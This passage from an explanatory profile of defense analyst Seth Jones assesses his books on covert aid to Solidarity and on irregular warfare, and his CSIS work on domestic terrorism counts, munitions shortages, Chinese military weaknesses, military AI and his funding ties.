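President Reagan approved the program, codenamed QRHELPFUL, in early November 1982. The Kirkus review of *A Covert Action* describes his order as a secret authorization for nonlethal aid to moderate opposition groups. The CIA gave money and equipment to intermediaries in the West, who smuggled copying machines, paper and cash into Poland. It also supported émigré journals and, from 1985, sent video equipment and computers. Officials ruled out weapons because Solidarity was a peaceful movement, and they hid the American role because the Polish and Soviet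 governments were already calling the union a CIA creation.

The fullest independent review is *A western in Warsaw*, by the Polish historian Brzeziecki (2019). He reports that the program cost almost $20 million over eight years. American aid to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army reached $250 million a year from 1985, roughly a hundred times the program's yearly average. Jones contrasted Poland, which became a democracy and joined NATO, with Afghanistan, which fell into civil war and then under Taliban rule. Brzeziecki answered that any such comparison must account for how different the two countries were.

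The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer thought *A Covert Action* should end any doubt about Reagan's central role in the unraveling of the Soviet empire. Jones was more careful, writing that Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity and the Polish people had won their own freedom, and that the covert program's supporters had not expected it to bring down Jaruzelski. Another reviewer, Brzeziecki, wanted Jones to say more about the Soviet economic crisis and Mikhail Gorbachev's policies, which made change possible across the region. He also found a few factual errors, such as a wrong first name for the underground editor Helena Łuczywo.

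Jones has good evidence of what the CIA sent and why, but weaker evidence of what difference the aid made, partly because the agency lost track of money and equipment once the intermediaries had them. The same people were also receiving other help. In a review of Charlie English's *The CIA Book Club*, the CIA (2025) says that its program for smuggling books into Poland was separate from the covert action campaign, and that Polish activists did much of their work independently of the book program. The evidence best supports the conclusion that American aid helped the underground keep publishing and, in 1989, campaign in an election, but it is unknown whether Solidarity would have failed without that aid.

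### Three Dangerous Men (2021)

In *Three Dangerous Men*, Jones moved from insurgents to rival states. He profiled Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff; Qassem Soleimani, who ran Iran's force for working with foreign militias until an American strike killed him in 2020; and Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission. He argued that all three had studied America's recent wars closely and concluded that they couldn't beat the United States in open battle and that it did badly in long, irregular conflicts.

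Each country therefore used methods short of open war. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with special forces and disinformation, and in Syria it relied heavily on Hezbollah and other militias for ground troops. Iran armed proxies from Lebanon to Yemen. China built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea, stole technology and put economic pressure on foreign companies. Jones complained that the Pentagon's plans and weapons were almost entirely for conventional wars. He expected fear of nuclear escalation to keep most competition short of such wars.

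He used more varied evidence than in the earlier histories. At the launch event, recorded in CSIS's *Book Launch*, he described using Gerasimov's presentations, Chinese military texts that he had to have translated, and commercial satellite images of Russian mercenary bases in Africa. He found that the English versions of Chinese government papers were often less aggressive toward the United States than the Chinese versions. He wanted Washington to spend more on languages and translation. He also called for a strategy based on democratic values, more effort to get information into closed societies, and close work with allies.

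In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Three Dangerous Men*, the Army officer Andrew Webster objected that Jones defined irregular warfare so broadly that almost any state action could count as war. He thought China's infrastructure loans, for example, were economic competition. Webster also found that the book often neglected the three men in favor of their countries. Jones had already defended the word "warfare" at the book's launch, saying he chose it deliberately because Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials thought of these activities as part of war. That is a good reason to study their ideas, but such a broad definition does little to help Washington decide which activities call for a military response.

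Another reviewer, Joshua Huminski, called the recommendations "a touch tame" in Diplomatic Courier's *Russia, China, Iran, and the Growing Threat of Irregular Warfare* and thought they mostly updated Cold War methods. He also asked why Moscow would fight a great battle on the plains of northern Europe when it could get similar results through information warfare.

Five months after the book appeared, Russia sent tanks, artillery and well over 100,000 troops into Ukraine, which made Jones's claim that America was preparing for the wrong kind of contest look much weaker. In January 2023 Gerasimov took command of the invasion himself. Jones had not told the Pentagon to ignore conventional war, and his argument about nuclear weapons concerned fighting between the great powers, which has not happened. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was not in NATO. Russian sabotage in Europe has also remained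 a worry, and CSIS lists a Bloomberg report from August 2026 in which he discusses it. Ukraine needed huge numbers of shells, missiles and air defenses, and Jones soon began writing about the American factories that could not make enough of them.

The choice of individuals is also out of date. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Communist Party leadership expelled Zhang in September 2026 after investigators accused him of disloyalty and taking huge bribes. Only one of the three men, Gerasimov, remains a possible threat to the United States.

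### How the five books compare

Four of the five books are narrative histories for general readers. Jones built them from interviews and documents, many of them recently declassified, and they are strongest on what officials knew and decided. The fifth, *Waging Insurgent Warfare*, rests mainly on a data set that lets him compare many wars, though the comparisons depend on how he categorized the wars.

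His sources may also explain why three reviewers with very different interests made similar complaints. Rouland blamed Jones's sources for an excessive focus on the Cold War, Heller thought Jones had adopted his official sources' sense of danger, and Brzeziecki felt the Soviet side of the story was missing. American decisions naturally play a large part in accounts drawn from American officials and files. *Three Dangerous Men* does the most to correct this, because Jones read what the other side had written.

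In Afghanistan, Iraq and Poland alike, Jones preferred a small American role in support of local people who were already resisting. His books differ more on how much that support can achieve. He presented it as a way to defeat the Taliban and al-Qaeda, but made his most modest claims about its effect in Poland, where the outcome was best.

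## What has he worked on at CSIS, and what does he say about weapons production and AI?

In his first years at CSIS, Jones still worked largely on terrorism, including attacks inside the United States. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he has written more about whether American industry could supply a long war with China.

### Counting domestic terrorism

For CSIS's *The Escalating Terrorism Problem in the United States* (2020), Jones and his colleagues compiled a list of 893 terrorist attacks and foiled plots in the country between January 1994 and May 8, 2020. They defined terrorism as the use or threat of violence by non-state actors to achieve political goals and create a broad psychological impact. They assigned each incident to one ideology.

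| Perpetrators | Share of attacks and plots | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 57% | 335 |
| Left-wing | 25% | 22 |
| Religious (all jihadist) | 15% | 3,086 |
| Ethnonationalist | 3% | 5 |
| Other | 0.7% | – |

The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused all but 109 of the deaths from jihadist attacks, and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 caused half of those from right-wing attacks. Jones and his colleagues therefore also looked at single years, and found that right-wing attackers caused most of the deaths in 14 of the 21 years that had fatal attacks. They concluded that white supremacists were probably the most serious threat, and predicted more violence around the 2020 election.

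The update that autumn, CSIS's *The War Comes Home*, covered 61 incidents from January to August 2020. The far right was responsible for 67 percent of them and the far left for 20 percent, up from 8 percent in 2019. Only five people died. Jones and his colleagues thought armed groups at protests were caught in a "security dilemma", in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. Jones had applied the same idea to European states in 2003. CSIS's *The Military, Police, and the Rise of Terrorism in the United States* found that 2020 as a whole had more attacks and plots than any other year since 1994. Jones (2021) presented the data to the Senate in August 2021.

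The coding is open to several objections. The right-wing category is very broad, combining white supremacists, anti-government militias, opponents of abortion and "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Most right-wing attacks in the 1990s were on abortion clinics, while most since 2014 were on individuals and religious institutions, so the category's total doesn't track any one movement. The count also gives a burned building the same weight as a mass shooting, and most left-wing attacks between 2000 and 2005 were on property connected with animal research, farming or construction. The number of foiled plots depends partly on whom the police are watching.

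The categories also changed within months. In June 2020, Jones and his colleagues discussed the Boogaloo movement, whose followers want a civil war, under right-wing extremism. By the autumn they were coding its four attacks as "other". Counting those attacks as right-wing would have put the far right's share at about 74 percent, so the change did not affect the ranking. CSIS's later *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* gives a total of 740 attacks and plots from 1994 to the start of 2025, which is 153 fewer than the 893 reported in 2020, even though it covers a longer period. CSIS must have dropped or redefined many of the older incidents, so the 2020 figure is best treated as out of date.

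### Empty Bins

Jones's *Three Dangerous Men* was about competition short of open war. The fighting in Ukraine then led him to ask what a war over Taiwan would require, and he answered in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, which CSIS published in January 2023.

The argument starts from a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which CSIS ran nearly two dozen times. Jones (2023) reports in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* that the American side typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. About 4,000 were Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missiles (JASSMs), which aircraft launch from a distance. The rest were about 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), 400 Harpoons and 400 Tomahawks.

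In every run, the United States used up its LRASMs within the first week. Early in the war, Chinese air defenses kept most American aircraft too far away to use short-range weapons. The LRASM could hit ships from beyond the range of those defenses, so the American side needed it most, but had few. The much-quoted warning that America would run out of weapons in "less than one week" therefore refers only to a few scarce types.

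Production could not fill the gap. An LRASM took nearly two years to make, and the proposed budget for 2023 would have bought 88. At that rate, replacing 450 would take more than five years. Jones gave several reasons why manufacturers could not simply speed up:

- **Orders:** The Pentagon's purchases rose and fell from year to year, and companies would not pay for new capacity without long contracts.
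- **Suppliers:** One company, Williams International, made the engines for most American cruise missiles, including both the JASSM and the LRASM. Another made the explosive and propellant materials for most missiles.
- **Factories:** Expanding a plant could take 18 to 24 months or more. Munitions plants also need empty land around them in case of an explosion.

Geography made this worse, because a Chinese blockade might cut Taiwan off, whereas Ukraine's allies could send weapons across its western border. The missiles would therefore have to be in the region before the war began. Jones recommended multiyear contracts, second suppliers for critical parts, larger stocks in the Pacific and faster arms sales to allies. He wanted enough capacity to fight at least one major war, and preferably two.

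These figures describe the stocks and budgets of 2022 and early 2023. They also depend on the designers' assumptions about tactics and how many missiles would hit. The most reliable finding is that the LRASMs ran out, because that happened in every run. In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions*, Loidolt describes a "growing chorus" of analysts, lawmakers and officers who also said that the country could not make enough munitions.

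### The Iran war and American stocks

The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 partly tested the argument. American forces fired 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks, according to Quillette's *China Is Ready for the Next War. America Is Not*. That is about 210 a week, compared with about 130 in the Taiwan wargame, even though Iran is a much weaker enemy than China.

The shortage of defensive missiles was at least as serious. The defense analyst Paul Scharre estimated in June that the United States had used roughly half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Scharre (2026) also noted that a Patriot costs about $4 million, while the Iranian drone it might destroy costs $35,000 or less. Jones was right that a high-intensity war would drain stocks quickly and that refilling them would take years. But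 his best-known figure was about anti-ship missiles, and the Iran war provides little evidence of how long those would last against a Chinese fleet.

Transfers to Ukraine had also depleted US munitions stocks less than the debate in 2023 implied. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* calls the transfers a minor factor, with one important exception, and lists heavy use in the Middle East even before 2026 among the reasons. American forces had reportedly fired 150 THAAD interceptors during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, and at least 135 Tomahawks at the Houthis in Yemen.

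Production has not caught up. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* concludes that three administrations have failed to deal adequately with the "empty-bins problem". It proposes measuring progress by how fast factories can make weapons, how quickly they can repair damaged ones and how many suppliers could absorb a shock. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (Dilts, August 2026) uses budget documents and company announcements to work out a realistic timeline for rebuilding. These studies come from Jones's own institution, so they aren't independent confirmation. But Scharre, who works elsewhere, also expects replacement to take years, and Quillette cites an Economist estimate that ammunition stocks would need seven years at current rates to return to their level before the aid to Ukraine.

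### The American Edge

In *The American Edge* (November 2025), Jones compared the arms industries of the great powers over about a century and argued that American dominance has depended on cooperation between government and private business. According to Quillette, he sees military innovation as a two-step process in which new technologies appear and armed forces then adapt them to the needs of the battlefield.

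His model is the Second World War, when President Roosevelt put William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, in charge of war production and Knudsen recruited other industrialists. Jones says the United States demobilized too quickly after 1945 and recovered its lead in the 1950s with the help of engineers such as Lockheed's Kelly Johnson, who designed the U-2 spy plane. During the Vietnam War, industry was so busy supplying the fighting that it neglected new technology. Harold Brown, the defense secretary for whom Jones's chair at CSIS is named, then backed stealth, precision weapons and satellite navigation to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces.

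Jones thinks the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did similar damage, because the Pentagon prioritized existing weapons over drones, lasers and cyber capabilities. He had advised commanders in one of those wars. He wants the government to cut regulation, buy weapons more steadily and draw on commercial technology companies as well as traditional arms makers.

Quillette's reviewer called the book "commendably frank" and raised no real objection, but largely shared Jones's belief that American primacy is worth preserving. The wartime comparison deserves more scrutiny, because Knudsen could convert the largest manufacturing economy in the world in 1940, and China now has that advantage. Quillette puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 232 times America's. Better cooperation with business would help, but it would not give the United States the industrial lead it had under Roosevelt.

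The most disputed part of his case is the claim that China is on a "wartime footing", which he was already making before the book appeared. In *And Thanks to a Crumbling Defense Industrial Base, America Is Not*, Jones (2024) disagreed with people who hoped that economic trouble would restrain China's military spending or who thought its forces were overrated.

Timothy Heath, a China specialist at RAND, gave the strongest reply when he testified to a congressional commission in June 2024. Heath (2024) cited Jones's article "Beijing Is on a Wartime Footing" and distinguished full mobilization from "national war preparation". Full mobilization means conscription and a large transfer of resources from civilian to military use, while national war preparation means cheaper changes to policies and procedures that would make fighting easier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Expert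 Says There’s ‘No Evidence’ PRC On a High-End War Footing*, he saw no evidence that China was ready for a major war. Several commissioners objected that a country moves toward war by degrees, and Heath agreed.

Jones has good evidence that Chinese factories are producing weapons quickly. In 2023 he cited US government estimates that China was acquiring advanced weapons five to six times faster than the United States. But "wartime footing" suggests a mobilized society, and Heath's distinction shows why fast production doesn't establish mobilization.

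Scharre's work also points to a problem with the proposed remedy, though he was not replying to Jones. He argues that the United States no longer has a clear advantage in drones or AI, since cheap drones are available everywhere and Chinese AI models are only months behind. If rivals can buy or copy the same commercial technology, companies can help the Pentagon keep up but are unlikely to give it a lasting lead. Scharre thinks success will depend on which military learns to use the technology best. This is close to Jones's second step, so the two men disagree more about how much the Pentagon can gain than about what it should do.

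### Drones and artificial intelligence

Jones treats AI mainly as something the military should buy from commercial companies and use faster. In CSIS's *The Tech Revolution and Irregular Warfare*, from early 2025, he blamed slow contracting, fear of risk and poor understanding of technology for the government's failure to do so. He expected AI to help in several ways:

- **Planning:** Units in the field could simulate thousands of approaches before a mission.
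- **Intelligence:** Software could search large amounts of text and satellite data and warn of an attack.
- **Influence operations:** Language models could translate and write messages for foreign audiences, including covert ones.
- **Targeting:** Models could help predict where to strike, as had happened to some degree in Ukraine.
- **Drones and robots:** Swarms could work in dense cities, and autonomous submarines could carry supplies into contested waters.

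He also said that China had deployed AI in surveillance and electronic warfare and used it to make deepfakes, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that cost a fraction of what American companies spent. He considered AI-made propaganda from China a threat, but saw AI-written messages as an opportunity for the United States.

Most of his list was about what AI might do, and he gave little evidence of how well it worked. Some of what he listed has since happened. According to Scharre, American forces used AI in the Iran war to rank targets and assemble strike plans, which was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle.

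In *The American Edge*, Jones calls China a major competitor in emerging technologies and wants the United States to build more autonomous systems. The review compares AI with radar and jet engines, but this comparison seems to be the reviewer's, not Jones's. Jones does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on limits to military AI.

### Peace Disease and other recent work

Jones's latest major report, *Peace Disease*, is about the weaknesses of the Chinese military. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) asked whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use its new weapons well in a war. The title is a term Chinese leaders and analysts use for the effects of going without combat. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did rather badly. Eric Heginbotham, a researcher at MIT, also helped design the Taiwan wargame behind *Empty Bins*.

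The three authors interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA. They concluded that it could have serious trouble in several areas:

- Each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions or cause disputes in battle.
- The navy is weak at submarine warfare and at finding enemy submarines.
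- The PLA has few overseas bases and limited transport, which would make it hard to fight far from China.
- Its services have little practice in fighting together, and it may struggle to hit targets that it has not planned for.
- Corruption has produced defective equipment and false training records, while purges have removed experienced commanders.

Ma (2026) reports in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* that exercises are often scripted and that pilot training has been mocked in Chinese studies as "nanny-style". China's air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967.

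Jones and his co-authors want the United States to attack Chinese military networks in wartime to create distrust between commanders and commissars. They also want many more cheap underwater drones, which could gather intelligence, lay mines and carry out strikes. In *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳賜山 (2026) summarizes the overall approach as imposing costs on China.

The findings are in tension with Jones's earlier criticism of people who called the PLA overrated. They don't contradict it outright, because a country can build weapons quickly and still use them poorly, and the report says China remains a formidable threat. But American planners would need to know how far these weaknesses offset China's advantage in production, and the interviews can't settle that. Most interviewees wanted to remain anonymous, many serve in rival forces, and they have seen the PLA in patrols and border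 clashes rather than in a major war. The report acknowledges that the US military also has no recent experience of fighting a great power.

Much of Jones's other work in 2026 has been about American vulnerability. His CSIS publication list includes "America's Military Is Dangerously Exposed" in The Wall Street Journal in August and "The End of American Sanctuary" in Foreign Affairs on September 3. Later that month he released a podcast with the chair of the House Intelligence Committee about threats to the homeland. In October, he and Kathleen Hicks, his predecessor at CSIS, discussed whether American industry could handle a war on two fronts.

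### Funding and outside ties

Jones recommends spending that would benefit some of his employer's donors. CSIS's corporate supporters have long included weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Lockheed makes the JASSM and LRASM missiles, so it stood to gain from the long missile contracts that Jones proposed in *Empty Bins*. CSIS's *Strengthening the U.S. Industrial Base with Hon. Dr. William A. LaPlante* records Jones thanking the military shipbuilder HII for sponsoring an event with the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer.

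CSIS replies that it takes no policy positions and that the views in its reports belong solely to their authors. It also discloses that general support to CSIS funded *Empty Bins*, with no direct sponsor, and that the Smith Richardson Foundation, a private grantmaker, funded *Peace Disease*. According to these disclosures, no company paid directly for either report. The wider conflict of interest remains, because general support can include corporate gifts and an institution that depends on donors has reason to keep them happy.

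His work for the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies is harder to assess. The firm's page on him doesn't state his role or name his clients, and it lists none of the books he has published since 2021, another sign that it may be out of date. If he still works there, readers of his advice on military purchasing should know which companies he advises.

There is no evidence that donors or clients changed his conclusions. Some of his advice could hurt established contractors, since he wants second suppliers and more business for newer technology companies. The Iran war showed that the shortage of missiles was real. The conflict of interest matters more for his judgments about how much to buy and how urgent the Chinese threat is, where the evidence leaves more room for opinion.
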